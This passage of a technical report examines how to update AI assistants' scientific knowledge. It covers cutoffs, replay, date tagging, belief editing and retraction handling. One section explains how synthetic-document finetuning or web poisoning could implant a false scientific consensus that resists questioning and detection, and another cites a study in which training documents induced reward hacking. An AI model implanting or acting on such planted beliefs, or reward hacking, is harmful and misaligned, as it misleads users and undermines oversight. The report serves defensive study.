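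Even a later stated cutoff may bring little new knowledge. Shankar gave the models multiple-choice questions about what happened on particular days and looked for the date around which their errors increased. For every Opus model from 4.7 to 5, that date seemed to be around the end of December 2025. Opus 5 has a stated cutoff of May 2026, but it seemed to have no knowledge beyond that of the models with a January cutoff, and a test on versions of software packages gave the same result. Shankar suspects that all these models share one pretraining run, but calls this speculation. If he is right, the Opus line's knowledge advanced only twice between May 2025 and August 2026, although its stated cutoff advanced three times.

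Documents that the companies publish under European law give another reason to doubt that a model has a single cutoff. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports that some of the data for Opus 5 is from as late as July 2026, two months after the stated cutoff. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives 6 August 2026 as the date of the latest data, more than three months after that model's cutoff. The late data may be mostly exercises and feedback for the final stage of training, which would teach a model little about recent science.

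A replacement model may also differ in other ways, such as how it writes, how readily it searches and what mistakes it typically makes, so a maintainer has to repeat the audit and measure again how strongly the model overreacts to evidence. A research group usually can't control when a new model is released. It can decide when to switch, but the developer may eventually force the switch by retiring the old model.

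### Continued pretraining and what it erases

Continued pretraining starts from the existing weights and runs the same next-token training on newer text. A finished assistant trained this way may lose some of its ability to follow instructions, so the developer often has to repeat the final stage of training. Forgetting is a harder problem, because the same weights store old and new knowledge, and adjusting them to predict new text makes them worse at predicting old text.

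*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public test of this. It trained small models, of one and three billion weights, on 114 monthly collections of Common Crawl web pages in chronological order, from May 2013 to July 2024. Each model got a large number of tokens from the first month, then a much smaller, equal number from every later month. The paper compared these models with seven others, each trained from scratch on everything up to its cutoff date, with the cutoffs about two years apart.

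One remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes old text into each update. If an update in month t has room for B tokens, the current month gets αB of them, and each of the t − 1 earlier months gets

(1 − α)B / (t − 1).

With α = 1/2, half the text in every update is new. With α = 1/t, where t is the number of months so far, every month gets an equal share, so by month 114 new text makes up less than 1% of the update.

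Li and colleagues measured perplexity on pages they had held out of training. The table gives the larger model's results as percentage differences from a model trained on all 114 months at once, so lower numbers are better. "Older", "current" and "later" describe the test pages' dates relative to the last month the model was trained on.

| Method | Older pages | Current pages | Later pages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
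| New text only | +8.5% | −1.1% | +15.6% |
| Half new, half replay | +0.7% | +0.7% | +16.3% |
| Half replay, with smaller and smaller adjustments | −0.2% | +1.6% | +16.6% |
| Equal shares for all months | +0.1% | +4.5% | +17.8% |
| New model every two years | −0.3% | +3.8% | +17.7% |

Training on new text alone gave the best results for the present but the worst for the past. Using old text for half of each update prevented nearly all of the forgetting but slightly weakened current knowledge. When the adjustments to the model were also made gradually smaller, the updated model roughly matched the series of new models on older pages and beat it on current ones, with 2.6 times less computation. This comparison slightly favors continued pretraining, because each new model had read fewer tokens than the updated one. When Li and colleagues matched the number of tokens, the new models did better.

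For keeping a range current, the results on separate subjects matter more than these averages. Replay helped with mathematics questions and with documentation for NumPy, a programming library from 1995. It hurt with PyTorch, a library from 2016, which is newer than much of the replayed text. On current PyTorch documentation, the model trained only on new text did as well as the reference model, but the one trained on equal shares of text from all months was 12.6% worse.

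Replaying old training text during retraining protects treatment recommendations that a field has dropped as well as theorems that are still true. Forgetting can likewise affect both. A maintainer wants the model to keep most of a field's old literature while changing its view of a small part of it, and so needs to sort the old text before replay, or at least give superseded findings less weight.

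Removing near-duplicates, as is usual, can also discard an update. A new version of a Cochrane review may share most of its text with the previous one but differ in a few numbers and the conclusion. A filter that compares documents across months might keep the old version and delete the new one. Li and colleagues removed duplicates only within each month by default, partly to keep edited pages on which a few key facts had changed.

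Their models are tiny by current standards, and perplexity is only indirect evidence of the positions a model would present. They also tried to build accuracy tests, but the results were too noisy to be useful. More recent evidence on commercial models is mostly indirect, like Shankar's quizzes, because companies don't publish how they update their models.

### Why new text can leave the old range in place

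Suppose that 1,000 web pages give a field's old verdict and that researchers and journalists add ten pages a month with the new one. After a year, the new verdict appears on 120 of 1,120 pages, or 11%. Even if nobody repeats the old verdict, the new one would take more than eight years to appear on as many pages. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that when claims in the training data conflict, models favour the one that appears more often or comes from sources that look trustworthy. Favouring frequent claims protects old verdicts, as we would expect from the counts of Cochrane titles in OLMo's training data. Favouring trustworthy-looking sources may protect them too, since the old verdict has had longer to get into textbooks.

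AI-generated text can add to the imbalance. OpenAI's summary lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the models that generated training data for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.4's knowledge ends in August 2025. If it explained a scientific question in 2026, the explanation would look new but could still contain the range of positions that were reasonable in 2025. The share of the generated text that concerns open scientific questions is not public and may be very small.

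The final stage of training could restore an old range of positions even when pretraining has taught the model the new one. Developers often score a model's practice answers against a rubric, a checklist that a person or another model applies, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Rubrics take experts a long time to write, so developers have good reason to reuse them. For example, a rubric written before a verdict changed might give two points out of ten for saying that the evidence on preventive antibiotics is too weak to draw a conclusion, and an assistant that gives the current position would lose those points.

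The usual mathematics of this training gives an idea of how much that could matter. The training rewards high scores but penalises the model for moving far from its starting point. If p(y) is the probability of answer y at the start and r(y) is its score between 0 and 1, the best compromise is a new probability proportional to

p(y) exp(r(y)/τ),

where τ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model starts by giving the current position 80% of the time and the outdated one 20% of the time. The outdated answer scores 0.2 more. With τ = 0.1, its odds go up by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and the model now gives the outdated position 65% of the time.

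This is an inference from how the training works, and nobody seems to have measured the effect on a scientific question. Real training uses thousands of rubrics, most of which reward clear writing or sound reasoning and don't depend on any scientific verdict. Still, an easy precaution is to give each rubric item that depends on a scientific finding a date and a link to an entry in the reference range, so that a change in the entry flags the item for review. A grading model also needs the current entry in its input, because otherwise it may mark a new finding as an error if its training ended before the finding appeared.

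### Attaching dates to the training text

Most training text reaches the model without a reliable date. A page from 2006 that calls the evidence too weak and a page from 2011 that reports a small benefit then look like a contradiction, though both were right when they appeared. In a simplified picture, a model trained on undated text gives answer a to question q with probability

p(a | q) = Σ_y p(y | q) p(a | q, y),

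where the sum runs over the years y in which people wrote about the question. If 70% of the text comes from before the verdict changed, the model gives the old verdict about 70% of the time. A model that learned the date of each document can use a single term of the sum, the one for the year the user cares about.

In 2022, Dhingra and colleagues added the year to news articles during training. Their models remembered facts from the training period better, were less overconfident about later years, and were easier to update with new articles. Li and colleagues list adding dates to documents as a promising idea that they did not test on their web data.

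The dates have to be right, which is difficult on the web. A crawler may collect a page years after somebody wrote it, as with the old copies of Wikipedia in newer crawls. Even a correctly dated page can have outdated content, such as a health page from 2026 that repeats a conclusion from 2006. Scientific papers and reviews have much better publication records, so a maintainer could start by dating those and leave the rest undated.

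A method that takes less compute is to finetune a finished model towards a target year. This means training it further on a small set of questions whose answers changed over time, paired with the answers for that year. Zhao and colleagues did this in *Set the Clock* (2024), after finding that Llama 2 mostly gave answers from earlier years even though its training data ran to 2022. Finetuning it towards 2022 improved its performance on that year's answers by up to 62%, even on questions that didn't mention a date.

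The model had presumably already learned much of the newer information, and the training made it more likely to use it. Such training would also help with scientific questions, where models such as GPT-5 have learned both the old and the new recommendation but can't identify when one replaced the other. It can't supply findings the model never learned. It could also teach a model that newer findings are always better, so that the model might favor a weak new preprint over a sound review. The training examples should therefore include questions on which the older answer still holds or the evidence has become less certain.

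A model that has learned to use dates also needs to be given today's date. Shankar notes that OpenAI's software adds it to every request to recent models. That date is usually some months after the training data ends, so the model has to treat its newest information as the best available while allowing for later developments.

### Editing single beliefs

Retraining a model on a whole literature seems wasteful when only one verdict has changed. Researchers have developed two main kinds of targeted edit, and Slocum and colleagues compared them with the simplest alternative, stating the desired belief in the prompt.

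The first kind changes selected weights directly. In simplified form, a layer of the model holds a table of weights W that turns an internal signal k for a subject, such as "the best temperature for baking a cake", into a signal v = Wk that leads to the answer. An editing program looks for a change Δ that makes the layer produce a new answer signal v′ for this subject:

(W + Δ)k = v′.

Many different changes would do this, and most would also disturb other knowledge. AlphaEdit, the method Slocum and colleagues used, takes a large sample of signals for things the model should keep and allows only changes for which Δ times each of those signals is zero, so their answers stay the same, at least in that layer. Each edit has to specify a subject, an old answer and a new one, such as changing a cake's baking temperature from 350 to 450 degrees Fahrenheit.

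The second kind, synthetic document finetuning, trains the model on invented documents in which the new belief is true. Slocum and colleagues did it in five steps.

1. They wrote a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the belief is true, including the background, the reasons for it and its consequences.

2. A language model proposed types of document, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and then ideas for each type.

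3. It wrote the documents, criticised them and revised them, until there were 40,000.

4. The researchers put a tag in front of each document and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the tag and the web pages, the model kept bringing up the new belief in answers to unrelated questions.

5. They trained the model to predict this text. To save computing, they trained a small set of added weights and left the originals alone.

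Writing the documents may cost more than the training. 40,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each come to 40 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs $10 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic, so first drafts would cost about $400, and revisions might double that.

### How deeply the new beliefs held

To be sure that the beliefs came from the edit, Slocum and colleagues used 24 false statements and tested most of them on Llama 3.3 70B. The statements included plausible events after the training cutoff, subtle technical errors (Roman concrete that repairs itself by absorbing methane), and blatant errors (gravity that weakens with the cube of distance). The tests covered three signs of real belief.

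The first test was whether the model used the belief in other tasks. After training on documents about hot ovens, for example, it had to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Both the prompt and the synthetic documents passed this test for most statements. AlphaEdit did poorly, often changing one consequence of a statement and leaving others as they were.

The second was whether the belief survived a challenge. The researchers told the model that its recent training had been false and asked it to reason from first principles. They also had another model argue against the belief for four turns. Prompted beliefs often collapsed, but beliefs from synthetic documents mostly held, and the trained models sometimes used details from the invented documents to try to persuade the opposing model. Longer reasoning made almost no difference. Qwen3-32B's reasoning included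 the fact that 350 degrees is the common advice, but its final answer was still 450.

The blatant falsehoods were less stable. A model that had learned the wrong law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the mistakes in a text.

The last sign came from probes, simple statistical tests that use a model's internal signals to predict whether the model treats a statement as true. Ordinary probes classified most of the statements implanted through synthetic documents as true and the facts those statements replaced as false. The researchers then trained stricter probes on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B to find any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and real knowledge. These detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about plausible earlier events.

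This is mostly encouraging for a maintainer with a true correction. A revised scientific conclusion usually fits with the rest of what the model knows, so it should be among the easier beliefs to add. The least plausible statements held up worst, which suggests that a finding that overturns a basic principle will be the hardest to add, even if it is correct. Slocum and colleagues also found that the method worked better in larger models, though they didn't test the largest commercial ones.

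Developers already use both prompts and synthetic documents. Willison (2026) quotes instructions to Claude that include a notice about the suspension of two models in June 2026 and explain that Claude knows about it only from that notice. A prompt can cover a few facts this way, but nobody could list every changed verdict in medicine in one. Anthropic reports using synthetic documents, as one part of aligning Claude, to convey the principles it should act on.

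Such training can have unintended effects. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed whether Claude cheats to get high scores but did not show how to cheat. Some documents made the models cheat more, and others made them cheat less. The result is preliminary, but it is a reason to be careful with texts that describe how AI assistants handle evidence. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that finetuning models on liberal or conservative conversations had a weaker effect on less closely related questions but still influenced the models' behaviour on a separate task.

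### Why a range is harder to edit than a fact

Unlike a baking temperature, which is one number, an entry in a reference range contains several positions, each with a standing, a grade of certainty and a date. AlphaEdit has no natural way to represent "low-certainty evidence of a small benefit, which an expert panel disputes" as a subject with one answer. A maintainer would have to split the entry into single claims, and the model could then learn each position without learning how they relate.

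Synthetic documents can express all of this, but the model may not learn the right confidence in each position from their proportions. Suppose the evidence gives "small benefit" a weight of 0.88 and "no effect" a weight of 0.12, and the training set has 35,200 documents that support the first and 4,800 that support the second. The model might then present both positions with roughly the right confidence, or it might adopt the more frequent claim completely. Slocum and colleagues studied only isolated facts, so their results don't show which would happen.

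It seems safer for every document to describe the whole range and give a date. "In December 2026, most of the evidence favoured a small benefit, with low certainty, and some specialists saw no effect" is a single plausible fact about a field, which is the kind of statement the method implants well. Because it is dated, a later update won't contradict it.

Other conclusions depend on a position. If "small benefit" lost its support, the model should also change its advice about children at high risk, its estimate of how many infections a clinic could prevent, and its suggestions for the next trial. Slocum and colleagues' method starts with a detailed description partly for this reason, because a single sentence doesn't determine what else should change. Their edited models did apply new beliefs to questions several steps removed. But someone who knows the subject has to decide which consequences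 follow. If the documents contradict everything the old position supported, the model may also drop conclusions that have other evidence behind them.

Such firm beliefs are a disadvantage when the range next needs revising. A model that keeps its position through four rounds of objections may also keep it when a search returns a good new trial that contradicts it. As a precaution, the training documents can describe what evidence would change the range, such as a large trial with a clear result, but whether this makes the beliefs easier to revise is untested.

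The work also grows with the number of entries. If 22 of 200 entries need a change within two years, as the ageing of systematic reviews would suggest, the maintainer needs 880,000 synthetic documents at the rate Slocum and colleagues used. Generating them is affordable, but nobody can read them all, and an error in one description would appear in 40,000 documents. Slocum and colleagues put 40 statements into one small model and did not report that this ruined it, which is some evidence that many edits can coexist. For most groups, a stored range is easier to correct, because an editor can change one sentence and see exactly what changed. Editing the model makes most sense for a few questions that users ask often, in models that must work without retrieval.

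### Implanting a false consensus

These methods don't require the new belief to be true. Slocum and colleagues mainly implanted falsehoods, and the hardest to detect were plausible statements about recent events. A false claim that most specialists have now abandoned a hypothesis would be such a statement. It contradicts no law of nature, few users could check it, and it would lead an assistant to leave out a position that belongs in the range.

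A company could train a model on invented documents to make doubts about its product seem settled, and a government could use the same method to discredit research it dislikes. Someone could also edit an open model and publish it as an ordinary update. Questioning the model might not expose the edit, because models trained this way have defended their beliefs with reasons from the invented documents. Someone without access to the weights might try something similar by filling the web with articles that later enter the training data, although developers' filters would probably remove some of them.

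An honest maintainer can cause the same result by misjudging a debate and editing the model accordingly. Every user then gets the same wrong account, with no link to a source that would let them notice the error. The α rule and a second person's approval matter more here than for a stored entry, because readers can't see a belief in the weights as they can see an entry and its date.

Openness about the edit would help with both problems. A developer can publish the description behind each edit, the reference entry it came from, and the names of the people who approved it. The developer can also keep the unedited model available, so that specialists who suspect a false consensus can ask both versions the same question and compare the positions they list.

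## Reducing the weight of superseded findings

Retraining and retrieval both draw on a literature that often contains far more pages supporting an abandoned conclusion than supporting its replacement. Search alone doesn't correct this imbalance. In *HoH* (2025), a benchmark for models that use search, the search methods returned outdated passages more than half the time, and these passages harmed the answers more than irrelevant ones did.

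A maintainer can give some text less weight, so that it appears further down the results in retrieval or the model sees it less often in training. The maintainer can lower the weight of everything as it ages, or lower a finding's weight only when later work has replaced it. Discounting by age is much easier because it requires only each document's date.

### Discounting by age

The usual formula halves a document's weight at fixed intervals:

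weight = 2^(−age/h),

where h is the half-life, in the same units as the age. Suppose 1,000 documents, all 15 years old, state the old view of a question, and 100 documents, all one year old, state the new one. With h = 5 years, each old document has a weight of 1/8 and each new one 0.87, so the old view still outweighs the new one by 125 to 87. With h = 3, the weights are 1/32 and 0.79, and the new view wins by 79 to 31. The balance tips at a half-life of about 4.2 years.

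The shorter half-life gives the right answer here, but it would also discount an old finding that is correct. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2009 trial of thigh-length compression stockings in about 2,500 stroke patients. Guidelines recommended the stockings to prevent blood clots in the legs. Clots were about as common with them (10%) as without them (10.5%), and 5% of the patients who wore them had adverse events, compared with 1% of the others. The trial is now 17 years old, so with h = 3 it would have 2% of the weight of a document published today, and a single new web page recommending stockings would outweigh it. Researchers have little reason to repeat a large trial with a clear result, so an age discount most heavily penalizes the studies that settled their question.

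Discounting findings by age would also reduce the weight of the evidence inside systematic reviews. Patsopoulos found that very recent studies are rare in most reviews that pool trials. Of 22 such reviews published around 2005 in leading general medical journals, 18 included at least one study from before 1996. An age discount would give a new review full weight but give almost none to the old trials it pools.

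Some retrieval systems use much shorter half-lives. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) describes one that, by default, ranks documents by

0.7 × similarity to the question + 0.3 × 0.5^(age in days/14).

The formula gives a document published today 0.3 for freshness and one from six weeks ago 0.04. Anything older than a few months gets practically nothing, so Cochrane's 2001 and 2019 reviews of antibiotics count as equally stale. That may suit news, but in most sciences it only favours whatever came out this month.

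A separate half-life for each subject works better. *Chronofy* (2026) tested a system that learns how fast each kind of information loses its value. The best decay rate ranged from 10 for political events to 0 (no discount) for stable medical diagnoses. Learned rates beat a preference for the newest document in every experiment. However, learning them requires labelled examples or an expert's judgment, and how to set them in a new field is an open problem. *EvolveMem* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, can change its half-life for each category of question or switch it off.

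### Models that already prefer recent dates

An age discount in the software may add to a bias toward newer text that the model already has. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) had seven models rank 100 passages by relevance to a search query. They then put an invented publication date in front of each passage, starting with 2025 for the lowest-ranked and going back one year per passage to 1926 for the highest-ranked. When the models ranked the passages again, the top ten became 0.8 to 4.8 years newer on average, and one passage moved 95 places.

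They also gave four of the models pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. They then put a 1980 date on the passage a model preferred and a 2025 date on the other. This reversed 8.9% of Qwen2.5-72B's preferences and 25.2% of Llama 3 8B's. Larger models generally changed their preferences less often.

These figures probably overstate the bias. The top ten passages started with the ten oldest dates, so even a random reshuffling would have made the top ten newer. Adding almost any text can also change a close choice between two passages. Fang and colleagues don't report a comparison run with the same date on every passage, which would have shown how much of the change was noise. A complete reversal would have made the top ten 90 years newer, so even 4.8 years is a modest shift. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the queries weren't about open scientific questions.

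A modest preference is still a problem when dates are unreliable. Fang and colleagues note that websites often reset a page's date after a trivial edit. A health page with a 2006 conclusion and a 2026 date would benefit from both the software's discount and the model's preference. The preference also doesn't usefully offset the old conclusions in a model's weights, because it affects only how the model ranks documents. A simple precaution is to hide the dates while the model ranks documents for relevance and restore them before it writes the answer.

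### How long findings last

If a half-life is supposed to reflect how long findings stay true, it should come from measurements. Poynard, Munteanu and colleagues (2002), in *Truth Survival in Clinical Research*, took the main conclusions of 474 papers on cirrhosis and hepatitis, published from 1945 to 1999. Six liver specialists judged each one without knowing when or where it had appeared. They considered 60% still true, 19% obsolete and 21% false. The half-life was 45 years. For surgery, The Rheumatologist's *Scientometrics & the Study of Being Wrong* reports that Hall and Platell arrived at the same figure in 1997. (It also gives their yearly loss as 0.75%, which at a constant rate would mean a half-life of about 92 years, so the surgical figure needs some caution.)

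With h = 45, the 1,000 old documents in the example have a combined weight of 794 and the 100 new ones have 98. A half-life that matches how long findings last therefore barely changes the balance between them. A half-life short enough to give the new view more weight than the old one discards most findings decades before they would normally fail.

The formula also assumes a constant rate of failure, which doesn't match these data. *Hirsch Index and Truth Survival in Clinical Research* (Poynard, Thabut and colleagues, 2010) describes a 2009 update in which 85% of conclusions survived for 20 years and 52% for 40. A constant half-life of 45 years predicts 73% and 54%. It also predicts that 46% would survive for 50 years, but the original study found 26%, according to Clough in *Keeping up with medical ‘truth’*. The conclusions held up well for two decades and then failed faster, so a constant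 discount rate reduces the weight of younger findings too much and that of the oldest too little.

Among randomised trials, 68% of negative conclusions survived for 50 years, compared with 14% of positive ones. Conclusions from meta-analyses survived less often than those from single studies, with 57% lasting 20 years, compared with 85% for randomised trials. The quality of a study's methods made no clear difference. These findings come from one specialty and depend on the opinions of six people about which conclusions had survived.

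A medical reversal occurs when a trial shows that an established practice is no better than doing less, or than what doctors did before. *A decade of reversal* (2013) reviewed ten years of one leading journal and found 363 articles that tested an established practice. Of these, 146 (40.2%) reversed the practice and 138 (38.0%) reaffirmed it. Discounting findings by age would have treated the reaffirmed practices the same as the reversed ones.

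Herrera-Perez and colleagues found 396 reversals among 3,017 randomised trials in three journals, which is 13% of all the trials and 24% of the 1,644 that tested an established practice. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* reports 64 reversals in leading cancer journals, or 13% of the 495 trials of established practice. Researchers are more likely to test practices they already doubt, so these figures don't measure the share of all medical practice that is wrong. But they show that reversals are common enough for a maintainer to need a routine way of recording them.

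### Linking a finding to what replaced it

The maintainer can keep a finding at full weight until later work bears directly on it, rather than discounting it by age. The maintainer then records a link from the finding to the later work, and the type of link determines what changes.

| Later event | Effect on the earlier finding |
| --- | --- |
| Retraction for invented or unreliable data | It stops counting as evidence |
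| Retraction for plagiarism | The copy stops counting, but the result may be sound |
| Correction | The corrected figures replace the original ones |
| Failed replication | Both results count, and the α rule gives the positions new weights |
| Updated review | The new version replaces the old one, and the trials in both keep their weight |

The row on plagiarism is based on a point in The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*, that why a paper was retracted affects whether its information might still be valid.

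Links can help new documents outweigh old ones, as the short half-life did in the example, without its side effects. Most of the 1,000 old documents probably repeat the conclusions of a few studies or reviews. If the software can trace 950 of them to a review whose conclusion has since changed, it can set their weight to zero. The 100 new documents then outweigh the remaining 50, and the stockings trial keeps its full weight because nothing has replaced it.

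This method falls short if the software can't trace enough documents. If it can trace only 850, the remaining 150 still outweigh the new ones. This could easily happen, because many web pages don't cite their sources. A gentle age discount, applied only to pages that the software can't trace, helps. With h = 10, even if the software traces only 800 documents, the other 200 have a combined weight of 71, which is less than that of the new documents.

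A link can also be wrong. Herrera-Perez and colleagues started with 415 apparent reversals and dropped 19 because a systematic review contradicted them. Of the remaining 396, reviews confirmed 209 and were inconclusive on 109, and the other 78 had no review. So a single contrary trial should lower a finding's weight, but the maintainer should treat the finding as replaced only when a review or a second independent trial agrees with that trial. That confirmation may take a long time in cancer medicine, since 41 of the 64 reversals there had no meta-analysis.

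Retractions are the easiest links to collect because journals announce them and public databases list them. Failed replications are harder to find. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) gives the example of ego depletion, the theory that using self-control temporarily leaves people with less of it. Many experiments and review articles supported the theory, but in 2016 a large replication across many laboratories found little evidence for the effect. If a search returns only the earlier papers, an assistant can summarise each one correctly and still make a coherent case for a theory that is in serious trouble. Chauhan proposes a machine-readable database of failed and null results, listing the hypothesis, method, outcome and effect size for each. Until a field has one, maintainers will have to enter its links by hand.

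Somebody also has to notice that a link is missing, so each finding needs a date for its next check. This is a better use for half-lives than weighting. If a field's findings have a half-life of h, a share x of them will have failed after

t = −h log₂(1 − x).

For x = 10%, this is 0.15h, or nearly seven years for liver disease and about nine months in a field where findings last five years. An entry in a reference range needs checking sooner than its conclusion alone would, because it also includes an effect size and a grade of certainty. In medicine, checking an entry two years after the last search is reasonable, given how fast systematic reviews go out of date.

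Open conjectures need a review date, but proved theorems don't. Many results in alignment research concern one model, and they remain true of that model after its developer replaces it. When the next model is released, somebody should check whether those results hold for it too.

### Retracted papers in AI answers

Retraction is the simplest test of whether a link reaches the reader, because the journal has published a formal notice. Results so far are poor, although nearly all of them come from models and products from 2025 or earlier.

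*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open models on 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of public attention. Journals had retracted all of them at least nine months before the models' cutoffs. Working offline from the title and abstract, the models classified 82% to 88% of the papers as not retracted. When they identified a retraction, they usually gave the wrong reason. Their answers often stated only that the supplied text didn't mention a retraction, so the models may have contained relevant information that they didn't use.

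When the models were given the full text of valid papers from eight journals, they wrongly reported a retraction in only 0.11% of their usable answers. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a harder test in which false alarms were much more common. Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers, which mixed retracted and valid work by the anaesthetist Joachim Boldt with papers by other people called J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Joachim Boldt's valid papers, compared with about 4.5% of the other authors' papers. The chatbots seem to have judged papers partly by the author's reputation.

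Access to a search tool or a database of papers does not reliably stop an AI from using retracted findings. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers in mid-2025. Each tool was asked for an overview of the paper's topic, relevant articles, a summary of the paper, whether the journal had retracted it, and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five correctly for eight papers. Three products sold for research (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) never got all five right for any paper. They also used retracted papers without a warning in the overviews and lists for six to eight of the 15 topics, compared with two or three for ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. The researchers suggest that the research products may depend on databases that are slow to register retractions. The scoring was strict,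 since "controversial" counted as a wrong answer.

In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) took conclusions from 93 retracted stem cell papers and asked chatbots which study had reached each one. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in about 47. Grok 3 based 69 answers on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in 32. DeepSeek invented references for 82 of the 93 questions. Naming the retracted study was the correct answer, so the answers that did this were at fault only when they left out the retraction.

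AI search assistants sometimes omit retraction warnings that their databases contain. The blogger aarontay, in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, tested several academic search assistants on a famous retraction and an obscure one. Ai2 Scholar QA reported the famous one, probably because later papers discussed it, but summarised the obscure paper as if it were valid. Undermind reported only the obscure retraction, because only that paper had "RETRACTED" in its title in Undermind's records. Scite's assistant omitted the warning on the famous paper, although Scite's own index marked it as retracted. When the blogger uploaded a PDF with "RETRACTED" printed across every page, ChatGPT and Gemini summarised it without mentioning the retraction.

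These results suggest that the software should look up the identifier of every paper, including those users upload, in a retraction database and add the paper's status to its title before the model reads it. Thelwall's models recognised the status in eight of nine answers about papers whose titles began with "RETRACTED". A template can then add the warning to the answer, so that the warning doesn't depend on the model. The same method would work for failed replications and updated reviews once somebody has linked them to the earlier papers.

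Chauhan suggests a score for checking the result:

R = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning)/(all papers cited as support).

An answer with 20 supporting citations, two of them to retracted papers without a warning, scores 0.90. Mentioning a retracted paper as part of the history doesn't lower the score, so an assistant can't raise its score by leaving the paper out. Retractions are so rare that a careless system may score 0.998 on ordinary questions, which makes the score informative only on topics with several retractions.

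### Keeping the old position on record

Some products, such as Scopus AI, filter out retracted papers. This keeps the papers from supporting an answer, but a researcher who already has one gets no warning. It is better to stop counting a superseded finding as evidence but keep it on record, with the dates between which specialists accepted it, how certain they were, and a link to whatever replaced it.

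A superseded position may return. When the liver specialists repeated their review in 2009, they changed five verdicts. They reclassified three conclusions from true to false or obsolete, but they also changed one from false to true and another from obsolete to true. A maintainer who has stored a record of such a position can restore it as easily as after a study is withdrawn.

Software that retires old facts has to allow for a retired position regaining support. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) compares sorting statements by date with a memory that explicitly marks one statement as replacing another. The memory has an optional guard against restoring a retired statement. This guard is useful when the system has only reread an old page, but it mustn't block a position that has new evidence behind it. To distinguish these cases, the software can require a new dataset, or the withdrawal of the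 study that displaced the position, before restoring it.

Readers also need the old position to understand earlier papers. A stroke trial from 2005 might have given compression stockings to every patient, and a reader today could mistake this for part of the experiment without knowing that guidelines recommended it. A 2008 article that calls for large, double-blinded trials of preventive antibiotics looks strange to a reader who knows Cochrane's 2011 verdict but not the 2006 one. The system in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* can answer a question as of a given date by searching only documents from before that date. A dated record would make such answers more dependable, since models are poor at recalling which guideline applied in a given year.

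A sentence that records a superseded finding should also say that it was superseded, because search tools split documents into short passages and a later model may train on those passages. If "Compression stockings prevent clots after a stroke" is separated from its "superseded" heading, it reads as support for the old view. "Guidelines recommended compression stockings after a stroke until a 2009 trial found no benefit" is accurate without a heading.

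## Testing that a revision worked

After an update, an assistant may keep giving its old answers, or it may get questions wrong that it used to get right. To check for both problems, the maintainer asks the same questions before and after the update, with the same wording and settings. Without the first run, nobody can tell whether a bad answer is new.

### Which questions to ask

The test needs questions whose range changed, questions whose range didn't, and questions that never mention the changed range but depend on it. The table gives examples for the antibiotics entry.

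| Group | Example | Good answer after the update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed | Do long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary infections in children? | Both current positions, with their certainty |
| Unchanged | Which bacterium causes most of these infections? | *E. coli*, as before |
| Dependent | If 20 of 100 children would otherwise have another infection, how many would antibiotics prevent? | About 4 if the benefit is small, none if there is no effect |

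It is hard for the assistant to answer the dependent question well by repeating a phrase. An answer of 13 would show that it still relies on the early trials, whose pooled risk ratio was 0.36.

The closest existing test is *ScienceMeter* (2025), which uses older papers that a model has probably learned, newer papers supplied in an update, and later papers that the model never sees. The model judges or writes claims from each. In computer science, the best methods preserved 85.9% of the old knowledge and taught 71.7% of the new, and models correctly anticipated 37.7% of the later claims. No method did well on all three. Results also varied by field, so a maintainer can't rely on results from another field. After one kind of training, Llama 3.1 8B kept over 90% of its knowledge in political science but only 72% in materials science.

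*ScienceMeter* also separates claims that a model now gets confidently wrong from claims it has become unsure of. When the models had to write the claims themselves, confident errors were about three times as common. A maintainer should record the two separately, because an unsure assistant at least gives the reader a reason to check. The test's new papers mostly add to the old ones without contradicting them, so it can't show whether a model drops a conclusion that later evidence has replaced.

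Unchanged questions need more attention than they usually get. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four open models to accept false facts, such as Lyon being the capital of France. They then asked about facts up to five links away from the false ones, where two facts are linked if they share a person, place or other entity. About 36% of the answers that had been right became wrong. Answers that also appear in many other facts were the most likely to change. A true correction probably does less damage, because it contradicts less of what the model knows. Still, the unchanged questions should cover the field's best-known facts as well as close neighbours of the changed entry, and should include perhaps 20 questions from unrelated subjects to detect a general decline.

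For dependent questions, *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests whether facts connected to an edited fact change with it. Methods that edit the weights directly averaged under 50%, and stating the change in the prompt worked better. However, *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) notes that facts placed in the input can interfere with unrelated questions. A group that only edits its stored entries therefore also needs to test questions whose answers should stay the same.

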